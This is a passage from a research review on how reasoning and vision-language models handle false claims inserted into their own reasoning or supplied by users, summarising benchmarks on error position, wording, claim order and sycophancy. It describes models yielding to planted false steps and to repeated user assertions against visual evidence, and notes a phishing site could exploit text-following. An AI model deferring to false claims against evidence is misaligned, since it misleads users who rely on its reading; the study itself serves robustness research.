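Most scores were close to 100 percent, whichever change the researchers made. When they inserted one wrong step 30 percent of the way through the reasoning on the logic problems, eight of the nine models still answered 94 to nearly 100 percent of them correctly. The smallest model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, scored 63 percent. The researchers then inserted five wrong steps, letting the model write a paragraph between them. Two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B, stayed at 99 percent, while the smallest fell to 46 percent.

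Changes near the beginning did more harm than later ones. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2-9B, a text model without special training for long reasoning. They altered one step of a correct solution and let the model continue. The final answer was wrong in 33.5 percent of cases when the altered step came a quarter of the way through, 27.4 percent at the halfway point and 22.5 percent at three quarters. Part of the reason is that an early error has more steps left to affect. The false statements in Lyu and colleagues' benchmark come at the very start, where this evidence suggests they would do the most damage.

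### Doubt phrases, paraphrasing and the cost of recovery

After an alteration, models often wrote something like "Wait, no" or "Wait, actually, is that correct?" Von Recum and colleagues call such remarks expressions of doubt. They had a language model judge whether each of the next 20 sentences indicated that the preceding reasoning contained an error or something irrelevant. The share of such sentences was 0.153 in unaltered reasoning. It jumped immediately after an alteration, with the smallest increase after harmless changes, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

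Doubt was slightly more common in continuations that ended correctly, but this is weak evidence that doubt helps, because an easily spotted error could produce both the doubt and the correct answer. Direct interventions give better evidence. Appending "Wait" to the altered text made models somewhat more robust, usually by a few percentage points. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that inserting statements of uncertainty steered four open-weight models away from wrong reasoning paths, but that on their own the models corrected fewer than 40 percent of errors, even when given the error's location.

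Paraphrasing had the opposite effect on doubt, and it caused the most consistent loss of accuracy of all seven changes. The paraphrases removed most of the hesitation, leaving a doubt rate of 0.068, and the models continued in the same assured style, at 0.076. An automated check judged that 92 to 98 percent of the paraphrases preserved the content, so altered meaning may account for a little of the harm, but style also seems to matter. A simple classifier reading the models' internal activations could tell paraphrased reasoning from unaltered reasoning with up to 99.6 percent accuracy. Style can therefore reveal that a model did not write a sentence, even though its input does not record who did.

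Recovery also takes extra text. The researchers compared the length of each altered run, excluding the inserted text, with that of the model's original reasoning. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning most, by 53 to 665 percent depending on the model. A wrong step added only 9 to 32 percent for eight of the models. The ninth, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about 390 percent more, but it wrote as much extra after a correct step from another model, so the error was not the cause. Paraphrasing shortened the reasoning of seven models by 22 to 62 percent and more than tripled its length in the other two.

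### Openings that the model did not write

An earlier study by Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, came to a much less favourable conclusion. It tested five R1-Distill models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, at least three of which von Recum and colleagues also used later. The researchers began each thinking block with inserted text and left the block open. The text was empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered version of the question, or a faulty solution to the right question. All four reduced accuracy on science, mathematics and coding questions. In the worst case, the model lost 92 percent of its original accuracy.

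When asked whether a solution addressed a given question, the models could often tell that an unrelated one did not, and the larger models were right almost every time. This ability did not carry over to text inserted into their own thinking blocks. With only the first tenth of an unrelated solution inserted, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, which was more likely to continue the unrelated reasoning.

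The researchers read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures on these short openings. In 28, the model continued in the style of the unrelated text. At least one expression of doubt appeared in 29 of the 30. Such phrases help only if the model then checks the right thing, and in these failures it questioned details within its current line of reasoning but never whether it was solving the right problem.

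Since the two studies share models, the explanation must lie mainly in their designs. Except when they paraphrased, von Recum and colleagues changed or added a single step after at least a tenth of the model's own correct reasoning. Yang and colleagues left the model with none of its own reasoning and often gave it an entire solution, including a final answer. They also did not restrict the test to questions that every model could solve, although they compared each result with the model's normal accuracy. von Recum and colleagues consider it less realistic to start a model on reasoning it did not write, and closer to an attack through the prompt. However, this also happens in ordinary use, when a model is handed another model's transcript.

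The text a model has already written seems to matter a great deal to its recovery from distracting reasoning. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested inserting such reasoning after the first paragraph of the model's own text, which usually restates the problem. Average recovery exceeded 83.5 percent for all but two models. The restatement adds no information, but it may keep the model on the question it was asked.

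Continuing another model's reasoning does less harm by itself. In one of von Recum and colleagues' additional experiments, QwQ-32B reached 97 percent majority robustness when it continued altered reasoning begun by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 99 percent when it continued its own. The small model scored about 67 percent when it took over from QwQ-32B, hardly better than the 65 percent it scored alone.

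Lyu and colleagues' false statements, like Yang and colleagues' openings, come before any of the model's own reasoning, but they are closer in size to a single altered step. Position alone cannot determine whether a model recovers, because most of the vision-language models recovered well from the same opening when the evidence was text. Correct reasoning beforehand does not reliably protect a model from a false visual claim either. In Zhu and colleagues' video experiment, models rarely refuted an error even when it appeared in the second or third step.

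### Calculating, reading and looking

The high robustness of text models may be partly due to their tasks. A model can catch a mathematical error by redoing the calculation, but it has to look at the image to catch a wrong colour. If that explains the difference, text models should resist errors wherever they can recalculate, and vision-language models should do well on mathematics for the same reason.

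The first prediction holds only when the calculation is easy. When Jia and Mu changed one number in Gemma-2-9B's correct solutions to primary-school word problems, 3.9 percent of the final answers were wrong. When they made the same kind of change in harder multi-step arithmetic, 64.5 percent were wrong. Gemma could in principle have recalculated in both cases. On the easy problems it usually reached the right answer without mentioning the altered number, presumably because it hardly needed the written step.

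Training also affects how often altered steps mislead a model. Jia and Mu tested R1-Distill, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a reasoning model's output, with three sets of questions. Altered steps led it to wrong answers in 3 to 17 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 41 percent for Gemma. Training may be one reason why von Recum and colleagues' reasoning models did so well.

The second prediction rests on a misreading of the mathematics questions in Lyu and colleagues' benchmark. The false statements in these questions misreport a quantity printed on the page, and calculation often cannot reveal the error. For example, if the exponent in 2⁸ = 4ˣ were misreported as 10, x would be 5, a whole number like the correct answer, 4. A model has to read the exponent to know that the statement is wrong. The models nevertheless used the image to recover on 78 percent of these questions.

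Replacing the images with text removes most of the difference between the domains. Mean recovery was 86 percent on photograph questions and 87 percent on mathematics, so a wrong colour is no harder to correct than a wrong exponent when the true fact is given in words. It is therefore more useful to distinguish reading text from recognising visual details than to distinguish mathematics from photographs. A photographed page of mathematics contains characters, which may be easier for a model to compare with a sentence than the colour of a pair of shorts.

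Jia and Mu found that errors in text did little damage on tasks the model found easy. Photographs also differ from text in this respect, since mean recovery was only 47.5 percent even on questions that the vision-language models answered with near certainty without an injected error. Jia and Mu measured ease by accuracy on a whole task, while the photograph study used the probability of a single answer, and the two studies tested different models. Still, finding a question easy seems to protect a model much less when the evidence is a photograph.

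## How wording, position and order change the effect

The same false fact about the same image can mislead a model on most questions or on only a few. The effect depends largely on how the inserted sentence presents the fact, where it appears in the reasoning and which claims follow it.

### Three wordings of the same false fact

Lyu and colleagues obtained their main results with bare statements such as "The walls of the bathroom are blue." On a quarter of their benchmark (250 questions per domain), they also inserted the same facts in two longer forms. One presents the fact as an observation ("Looking at the image, the walls of the bathroom are blue"), and the other as part of the task ("The problem gives the following condition: the walls of the bathroom are blue"). All three forms come at the start of the thinking block. The table shows recovery rates on the photographs, with each model's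 three rates measured on the same capable items.

| Model | Bare statement | Observation | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 83.6% | 79.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.6% | 40.6% | 55.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 58.3% | 40.1% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 51.5% | 36.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.3% | 35.4% | 28.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.2% | 42.2% | 7.8% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 47.5% | 41.4% | 18.7% |
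| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.5% | 21.8% | 33.0% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 16.9% | 4.5% | 54.5% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 15.1% | 1.4% | 18.0% |

The observation form lowered recovery for all ten models, by 13 points on average. For Gemma-4-26B, InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers doubled the number of photographs to 500, MiMo-VL's drop grew to a clear 12 points, while InternVL3.5's became a gain of 1.5 points. The effect on photographs is therefore well supported for eight of the ten models.

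Wording the false claim as an observation of the image, rather than as a bare statement, reduced mean recovery from 81 to 56 percent on mathematics and from 73 to 64 percent on charts. MiMo-VL solved 2⁸ = 4ˣ correctly despite a bare statement that the exponent was 10, but when the same claim began with "Looking at the image", it worked from 2¹⁰ and answered 5. The drop may be smaller on photographs partly because some models' recovery was already low, with Kimi-VL and ERNIE-4.5-VL below 17 percent.

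Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that models are less inclined to check a claim when the reasoning presents it as already checked. Merely mentioning the image does little harm, since the neutral sentence in their main experiment also mentions it, and models kept 94 percent of their correct answers on photographs. But that sentence only introduces a look at the image, whereas the observation form reports what was seen. Another possibility is that sentences beginning "Looking at the image" were mostly accurate in the models' training data, so the phrase itself makes a claim more credible. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

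The condition form did not consistently raise or lower recovery. On photographs, it lowered recovery for six models and raised it for four. InternVL3.5-8B lost 40.4 points and Kimi-VL gained 37.6. The injected condition contradicts the image and is also absent from the question, so a model could reject it by rereading the question without using the image. That might explain Kimi-VL's gain, since it corrects false statements far better against text than against photographs. However, InternVL3.5-8B is even better with text, and it lost the most. A model that accepts the condition may also be treating the question as hypothetical, which is a different mistake from misjudging the picture.

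Kimi-VL's gain did not extend to charts, where its recovery barely changed, or to mathematics, where its recovery fell by 20 points. The largest change in the comparison was on charts, where the condition form cut Qwen3.6-35B's recovery from 83.3 to 23.5 percent.

A ranking of models based on one wording can therefore be misleading. On photographs, InternVL3.5-8B's recovery rate was 31 points higher than Kimi-VL's after bare statements but 47 points lower after stated conditions. All three wordings place the claim in the model's own reasoning, and moving it to the user's prompt changes the ranking again.

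### Errors in earlier and later steps

Lyu and colleagues always put the false statement first, so their results do not show how its position changes the effect. Zhu and colleagues varied the position in their video experiment, placing one error in the first, second or third step of otherwise correct reasoning. The table shows averages across their five models. As before, contamination means accepting the error, justifying it or wavering over it.

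| Type of error | Correct answers: step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Contamination: step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 39% | 39% | 56% | 84% | 88% | 84% |
| Attribute | 58% | 65% | 67% | 60% | 64% | 65% |
| Relation | 48% | 56% | 71% | 79% | 72% | 67% |

For all three types of error, models answered correctly more often when the error came in the third step than when it came in the first. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the correct text before a later error, not to better use of the video. The contamination rates fit that explanation. With wrong entities, moving the error from the first step to the third raised correct answers by 17 points, but contamination remained as common. LongVILA-R1-7B went from 41 to 71 percent correct while its contamination rate rose from 82 to 85 percent. It presumably kept the wrong object in its account of the scene but drew its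 answer from the two correct steps before the error.

The steps differ in content as well as position, so an error in the third step may concern a fact that matters less to the answer. With 100 samples, a difference of a few points between steps is also weak evidence that position matters.

The evidence on repetition is weaker still. The researchers removed one of two mentions of a false word and measured the change in contamination. The largest reported fall was 22 points, or 6 of 27 samples, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a wrong entity in the second step. In two of the comparisons, contamination rose. A single mention seems to cause most of the contamination, but these comparisons could easily miss a moderate effect of repetition.

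### Conflicting claims in a model's own reasoning

Models also contradict themselves without inserted reasoning steps. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?*, collected about 111,000 pieces of reasoning from two sizes of Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V. The questions, from four public benchmarks, concerned spatial relations, counts and fine visual details.

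The researchers use the word "look" for a place in the reasoning where the model writes down what it sees. They identified looks from the text alone and did not measure whether the model drew on the image again at that point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read each piece of reasoning without the image, listed the visual claims and marked those that conflicted. Two claims conflict if they describe the same attribute of an object, cannot both be true, and the model retracts neither. Open corrections, such as "Actually, the sign points to the left", and hypothetical statements do not count as conflicts.

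By this definition, 42 percent of the samples contained at least one conflict. The share ranged from 38 to 46 percent across the models and from 32 to 54 percent across the benchmarks. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly wrote that a beach sign pointed left, later wrote that all the signs pointed right, and based its wrong answer on the later claim. Human annotators checked 800 pieces of reasoning and agreed with Claude on 98.7 percent of them, but they could see Claude's verdicts, which may have raised the agreement.

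Claims from later looks at an image were about as accurate as claims from earlier looks, so accuracy gives little reason to rely on the later claim. Human annotators compared more than 600,000 claims with the images. Because harder questions tend to produce more looks, Ma and colleagues only compared pieces of reasoning with the same number of looks. They report results for the four most common groups, which cover 46 percent of the total. Within each group, the accuracy of claims about the attribute in question stayed within one point from the first look to the last. From one look to the next, 4.2 percent of claims changed from correct to wrong and 4.0 percent from wrong to correct. Later looks mostly repeated what the model had already written, and only 20 percent of samples contained a look that added information.

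Answers tended to agree with the later of two conflicting claims. When a correct claim came first and a wrong one later, 68.9 percent of answers matched the wrong claim and 24.6 percent the correct one. When the wrong claim came first, 81.4 percent matched the later, correct one. These figures do not show that order decides the answer, because a model may already favour an answer for other reasons and its last description of the image may reflect that preference.

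### The same two claims in both orders

To test order directly, Ma and colleagues took one correct and one wrong claim from the same piece of reasoning. They kept the full reasoning, removed the final answer and added the two claims at the end of the thinking block in each order. In further runs, they replaced the second claim with a neutral one, which was correct and similar in length but described another part of the image and had no bearing on the question. The tested model had written all of these sentences itself.

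| Claims added before the answer | Mean accuracy | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, then wrong | 20.9% | 17.8–23.9% |
| Wrong, then correct | 82.8% | 79.6–85.4% |
| Correct, then neutral | 89.4% | 86.7–91.2% |
| Wrong, then neutral | 13.9% | 12.1–16.5% |

Swapping the two claims changed accuracy by 62 points, although the content was identical. Reworded claims produced almost the same result, with accuracy of 21.7 and 82.6 percent, so the effect does not depend on repeating the model's exact sentences.

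An earlier claim can determine the answer, and it loses most of its influence only when a conflicting claim follows. When a neutral claim of similar length followed the first claim, accuracy was 89.4 percent if the first claim was correct and 13.9 percent if it was wrong. Distance from the answer therefore does not explain the loss of influence, because the neutral claim leaves the first claim about as far from the answer as a conflicting claim does.

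An earlier claim keeps some of its effect when a contradictory claim follows it. Accuracy was 7 points higher when a correct claim came before the wrong one than when the wrong claim came before a neutral sentence. A wrong claim before the correct one lowered accuracy by about 7 points.

Some of the added claims practically state the answer, such as "The crow is closer to the camera than the silver car" for a question about which of the two is closer. The order effect might be weaker for claims that supply only one fact among several. Models may also have learned that a later statement that contradicts an earlier one is usually a correction. A short notice that the two claims disagree considerably weakens the preference for the later one.

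Order also matters in text-only models, though more in some than in others. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) gave three models a passage and earlier reasoning based on a different version of it, then had them answer without further reasoning. Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B followed the passage 27 to 37 points less often when it came before the outdated reasoning than when it came after. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b dropped by only 7 points on one set of questions and 20 on the other. For two Qwen3 models, keeping only the last line of the reasoning gave accuracy within 2 points of keeping all of it, so most of the useful content was at the end.

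In most vision-language models the image comes before the reasoning, as the passage does in the less favourable arrangement. This could put the image at a disadvantage against anything the model writes afterwards. But the order cannot fully explain the poor results on photographs. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the photographs with written descriptions, which also came before the reasoning, average recovery was still 86 percent.

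### Why early errors and late claims can both matter

In the video results, errors in the first step did the most damage. This seems to conflict with the finding that the last claim usually determines the answer, but the experiments differ in what follows the error. Zhu and colleagues inserted a single error and let the model continue. An error in the first step has no correct steps before it and leaves the most reasoning that can build on it. Ma and colleagues placed two rival claims at the end of finished reasoning, directly before the answer, so no further steps depended on either.

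Experiments on arithmetic also seem to conflict. Jia and Mu found that altered steps did less harm when they came later, but tested no position beyond three quarters of the way through. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) also tested the final step, using Qwen2.5-7B and primary-school word problems. A wrong number in the final step lowered accuracy by 52 percent, compared with 15 percent in the second step. The last step normally gives the result, so an error in it can pass directly into the answer.

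Some wrong answers take hold early. *The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, 2026) examined multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered incorrectly after reasoning on its own. It measured how strongly the model favoured each option at the start of its reasoning and after each quarter of it. In 33.8 percent of these errors, the wrong option was ahead by the halfway point and stayed ahead. In the rest, the model settled on its wrong answer only in the second half. Because the sample contains no correct answers, it does not show how often the model abandons an early mistake.

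These results suggest that an early false statement does lasting harm mainly when the model writes nothing later that contradicts it. If the model looks again and writes down the correct fact, its answer will usually follow that fact. This is an inference, because neither Zhu and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues varied both the position of an error and whether a later statement contradicted it. A direct test would insert a false statement at the start of the reasoning and a correct one at different points after it.

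Comparing the same models across studies does not settle whether a false claim's position changes its effect. GLM-4.1V-9B recovered on 58 percent of Lyu and colleagues' photograph questions when a false statement opened its reasoning, but answered only 13 percent of Ma and colleagues' questions correctly when a wrong claim came near the end, followed by a neutral one. Kimi-VL did badly in both studies, at 20 and 17 percent. Lyu and colleagues selected questions that each model could answer reliably, whereas Ma and colleagues selected questions on which the model had contradicted itself, so Ma and colleagues' questions were probably harder regardless of where the false claim appeared.

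## False claims and explanations supplied by users

Users can also put false claims about an image in the prompt, for instance in a caption, a hint or an argument, without inserting anything into the model's reasoning. A model that accepts such a claim may be showing sycophancy, or agreement with users against the evidence. *V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this tendency to the later stages of training, which reward models for following instructions closely. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already studied it in language models (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ICLR 2024).

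A model may follow a false caption for reasons other than sycophancy. It may favour text over images regardless of who wrote the text, or it may treat the user's sentence as a condition of the task. Sometimes the user does know more than the picture shows. Most experiments record only how often the answer follows the text, so their results don't distinguish sycophancy from these other explanations.

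### False descriptions next to an image

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten models on 3,000 questions about photographs, documents and visual mathematics. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct and a false description, both detailed enough to answer it without the image. Another 2,500 questions asked which brand a web page belonged to. The text for these was the page's HTML, which named the wrong brand in the false version. A sentence before the text warned the models that the text might contain errors.

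Each model also answered from the image alone and from the text alone. On questions where those two answers differed, the researchers counted how often the answer based on both sources matched the text-only answer (T) or the image-only answer (I):

text preference ratio = T / (T + I)

The table shows this ratio for false text.

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Visual mathematics | Website brands |
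|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% | 1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29% | 37% | 70% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku | 83% | 48% | 77% | 6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59% | 57% | 61% | 60% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 88% | 84% | 59% |

The results in the table depend heavily on the task, though the models are now several generations old. Claude Haiku mostly followed false descriptions of photographs but almost never followed a false brand name. Molmo-7B-D followed both, and its accuracy on brands fell from 87 to 41 percent. A phishing site could exploit this weakness by putting another company's name in its code.

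The ratio can understate the damage because it leaves out answers that match neither source. On photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29 percent, but its accuracy fell from 86 to 51 percent.

Some models favor the image instead when it conflicts with text. Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, built five datasets of mismatched images and text, and subtracted the percentage of answers that followed the text from the percentage that followed the image. Depending on the task and model, the difference ranged from +56.8, a clear preference for the image, to −85.1, a very strong preference for the text. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) reports that conflicts between image and caption reduced the accuracy of InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision far more when the models were asked to report the caption than when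 they were asked to report the image.

The evidence on how question difficulty affects reliance on text is mixed. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that models favoured text on simpler questions and shifted towards the image on more complex ones. But six of the ten models that Deng and colleagues tested followed false text most on visual mathematics, the task on which all ten were least accurate without that text. Certainty may predict which source a model follows better than difficulty does. In the same study, models tended to follow whichever source, used alone, gave them the more certain answer. When both sources left them uncertain, they often gave an answer that matched neither.

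Models also don't always follow the most recent source. Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, followed the text more often when it came before the image than when it came after.

### Arguments for a wrong answer

A user who argues for a wrong answer puts more pressure on a model than a caption does. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, measured this with ConText-VQA, a benchmark of 920 multiple-choice questions about photographs. They started with 2,000 questions and kept those that all eleven tested models answered correctly. For each question, they picked the wrong option to which the models had given the highest average confidence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four kinds of message in its favour. In one example, the highest bird in the picture is flying and the messages claim that it is sitting:

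- *Repetition* insists on the wrong answer without giving a reason.
- *Logical appeal* misreads visual details, citing folded wings and a lack of motion blur.
- *Credibility appeal* presents similar claims as the judgement of an expert in image processing.
- *Emotional appeal* describes a calm bird at rest.

Every message also states that the answer should be "sitting", not "flight". Every model started at 100 percent accuracy by design. After one message, mean accuracy fell to about 52 percent, an average drop that Zhang and colleagues report as 48.2 percent. The table shows accuracy after one message.

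| Model | Repetition | Logical | Credibility | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 91% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 80% | 86% | 87% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76% | 45% | 59% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% | 43% | 59% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 11% | 17% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17% | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Mean of all 11 | 51% | 44% | 51% | 62% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted most arguments but gave in much more often to simple repetition. The two open-weight models in the table were most vulnerable to logical appeals and resisted repetition fairly well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repetition mainly sways proprietary models, perhaps because their developers tune them strongly to follow instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash does not fit this pattern because it did far worse against arguments than against repetition.

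The explanation may still hold for the two strongest models. A capable model can check an argument's claims against the picture and reject them, but repetition gives it nothing to check and may work more like an order. If so, a competing order should weaken its effect. The researchers added a line to the system prompt telling the four proprietary models to examine the image carefully and answer based on what they saw. For three of the four, this helped more against repetition than against any other kind of message. But the gains were limited, with GPT-4o mini rising from 17 to 33 percent and GPT-4o from 26 to 32 percent.

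The first message caused most of the drop in accuracy. The researchers sent up to three more on each question that a model still answered correctly, after which accuracy was 79 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 percent for GPT-4o mini. They stopped once a model switched to a wrong answer, so the test can't show whether it would have switched back. InternVL3-8B became less certain even when it kept the correct answer. The share of these answers to which it gave a probability above 99 percent fell from 85 to 39 percent.

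The researchers turned off thinking mode for all models and required a strict answer format. The models therefore could not compare the argument with the picture in writing, and the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

### A user's premise and the model's own expectations

A false claim may be harder to reject when it matches what the model learned in training. To separate the influence of the user's claim from that of training, Wang and colleagues built 4,026 test questions from about 800 sets of images. Some questions are neutral but ask about an unusual image, such as one showing an object in a colour it rarely has. Others pair an ordinary image with a false premise from the user. The hardest pair an unusual image with a false premise that describes what is normally true.

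Each cell gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, then on open-ended ones. The means are calculated from the published scores of all twelve models.

| Model | Unusual image, neutral question | Unusual image, false premise | Ordinary image, false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% / 80% | 95% / 77% | 79% / 71% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77% / 69% | 77% / 66% | 83% / 78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80% / 74% | 82% / 63% | 85% / 56% |
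| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80% / 71% | 74% / 62% | 77% / 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% / 62% | 55% / 49% | 60% / 65% |
| Seed 1.6 | 62% / 58% | 51% / 44% | 70% / 63% |
| Mean of all 12 | 74% / 67% | 70% / 58% | 73% / 57% |

Comparing the first two columns gives the best estimate of the user's influence because both use unusual images. Adding the false premise lowered mean accuracy by 4 points on multiple-choice questions and by 9 on open-ended ones, where all twelve models got worse. Even without a claim from the user, the models missed about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions, because of either expectation or poor vision. Counting every wrong answer as sycophancy would greatly exaggerate it.

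The last column is harder to interpret, because the benchmark never pairs an ordinary image with a neutral question. Wang and colleagues take GPT-5.1's high score there as a sign that it relies on explicit instructions, but ordinary images may be easier. The open-ended questions in this column also ask the model to explain the scene under the false premise, so a model that goes along with it may be doing what the user asked.

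These losses are much smaller than the 48-point loss in ConText-VQA, but the models and the type of pressure differ. V-FAT states a premise, while ConText-VQA tells the model that the correct answer is wrong and usually gives reasons.

V-FAT also compares two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one of which reasons before answering. The reasoning version scored about 2 points lower on average on multiple-choice questions and 3 points lower on open-ended ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that it uses the extra text to justify the user's premise or its own expectations. The scores give little support to the idea that it justifies the user's premise. On multiple-choice questions, the reasoning version trailed most, by about 4 points, when the user made no claim, and it scored no lower when a false premise accompanied an unusual image.

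### Captions with a disclaimer

Zhao and colleagues, whose test of false reasoning is described earlier, ran a parallel test called Wrong-Caption. It puts a false caption before the question, such as one that describes an orange cat as lower than a white boat when the cat is higher. Accuracy fell substantially in the five open-weight models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and fell less in the closed models.

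The content of the caption caused the loss. An empty caption ("This is an image.") left accuracy almost unchanged, and a correct caption raised it considerably.

Adding a disclaimer such as "But I could be wrong" after the false caption recovered part of the lost accuracy, and often brought closed models close to their normal level. But the same disclaimer after a correct caption lowered accuracy. The disclaimer seems to make models give any caption less weight. If it had prompted them to check the caption against the image, they should have kept most of the benefit of a correct one.

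When models answered correctly after a false caption, most described the image without mentioning the caption. Closed models often identified the conflict but sometimes tried to reconcile the two. One reinterpreted a cooler in the image as a "bucket" to match the caption.

### The same sentence in the prompt and in the reasoning

Lyu and colleagues tested whether models rely more or less on a user's statement than on one in their own reasoning, which the results above don't show. On 250 questions per domain, they moved the bare false statement from the start of the thinking block to the end of the user's prompt. The two places are separated by little more than the markers between the user's turn and the model's reasoning, so the main difference is that the claim now comes from the user.

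Each cell gives recovery with the statement in the reasoning, then in the prompt, on the same capable items.

| Model | Photographs | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 84% → 37% | 99% → 87% | 100% → 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64% → 34% | 85% → 89% | 94% → 97% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 58% → 38% | 81% → 89% | 82% → 92% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 52% → 68% | 83% → 89% | 85% → 80% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50% → 70% | 82% → 83% | 93% → 91% |
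| InternVL3.5-8B | 48% → 24% | 60% → 93% | 74% → 96% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 48% → 51% | 91% → 93% | 71% → 94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% → 68% | 62% → 86% | 88% → 93% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 17% → 64% | 44% → 93% | 68% → 93% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 15% → 62% | 44% → 95% | 59% → 92% |
| Mean | 47% → 52% | 73% → 90% | 81% → 89% |

Mean recovery on photographs barely changed when the false claim came from the user instead of the model's own reasoning, because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Kimi-VL and ERNIE-4.5-VL, which usually accepted false statements in their own reasoning, rejected most of them when they came from the user. Gemma-4-26B did the reverse. The three models that recovered best from false reasoning on photographs recovered on only 34 to 38 percent of questions when the claim was in the prompt, while the three that had recovered worst did so on 62 to 68 percent.

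The models that were best at resisting one kind of error were worse at resisting the other, so a single preference for text over images can't explain both. Poor vision can't explain this reversal either, because each model was given the same pictures in both conditions.

On mathematics questions, Gemma recovered nearly every time when the false number was in its reasoning, but only 58 percent of the time when the user stated it. A user who says "Solve the problem shown in the image" and then gives a different exponent could be correcting the problem, so Gemma may have solved the corrected version. That explanation works less well for photographs, where calling black shorts blue doesn't change the question.

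On charts, nine of the ten models recovered more often when the claim was in the prompt, although the gain was under 2 points for two of them. InternVL3.5-8B's recovery rate rose 34 points on charts but fell 24 on photographs, so how readily a model accepts users' claims can vary with the type of image.

Zhao and colleagues' box-drawing task also separates the two influences, this time in models trained from the same starting point. The figures show how much of its overlap with the correct box each model lost.

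| Model | False hint in the prompt | False hint in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Video-R1 | 52% | 19% |
| SpaceR | 39% | 80% |
| Vision-R1 | 13% | 11% |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6% | 22% |

Video-R1 was much more vulnerable to the prompt than to the inserted reasoning, while SpaceR and VLAA-Thinker were much more vulnerable to the reasoning. Further training can evidently affect the two weaknesses separately. This comparison is looser than Lyu and colleagues' because the prompt and the reasoning are worded differently. The prompt mentions only "an object" on one side of the image, which could be true of some other object, whereas the inserted reasoning includes an instruction to focus on that side.

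### When it makes sense to follow the user

A model should sometimes believe a user over its own reading of an image. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model reads such images correctly with probability m, and the user is right with probability u. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the odds that the user is right are

u(1 − m) / [m(1 − u)]

If a user is right 90 percent of the time and a model reads a blurred image correctly 80 percent of the time, the odds are 2.25 to 1 that the user is right when the two disagree. If the image is clear and the model reads it correctly 99 percent of the time, the odds are 11 to 1 that the user is wrong. A sensible model would therefore defer to the user often on ambiguous images and rarely on clear ones.

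In current models, the initial probability assigned to the correct answer only weakly predicts whether the model will resist a false caption. Zhao and colleagues measured this with AUROC, on which chance is 0.5, and found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for five open-weight models. In ConText-VQA, all eleven models had answered every question correctly before one message changed about half of their answers. Ambiguous pictures are unlikely to account for so many reversals.

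The user's reliability also matters, and a model usually has little information about it. If a test contains only false claims, a model can do well by rejecting everything users say. Deng and colleagues included correct descriptions partly to prevent this. The comparison between prompt and reasoning covers only false statements in the prompt, so Kimi-VL's improvement could partly reflect a general distrust of users' claims.

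Users may also know things that an image cannot show. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a medical scan with a mistaken summary in the patient's record, where the model should rely on the scan. But the record may also describe symptoms that help interpret the scan, so ignoring the record would cause other errors. A useful assistant would point out the conflict and ask about it.

Most of these benchmarks do not allow such a response, and models seldom choose the nearest alternative when it is offered. When Zhao and colleagues added an "I'm not sure" option, false captions increased its use by less than 3 percentage points in each of the five open-weight models. The problem also occurs outside conversations with users. When a model grades another agent's work, the agent's written account can sway the verdict even if the screenshots contradict it.

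## Why a visible image fails to correct the text

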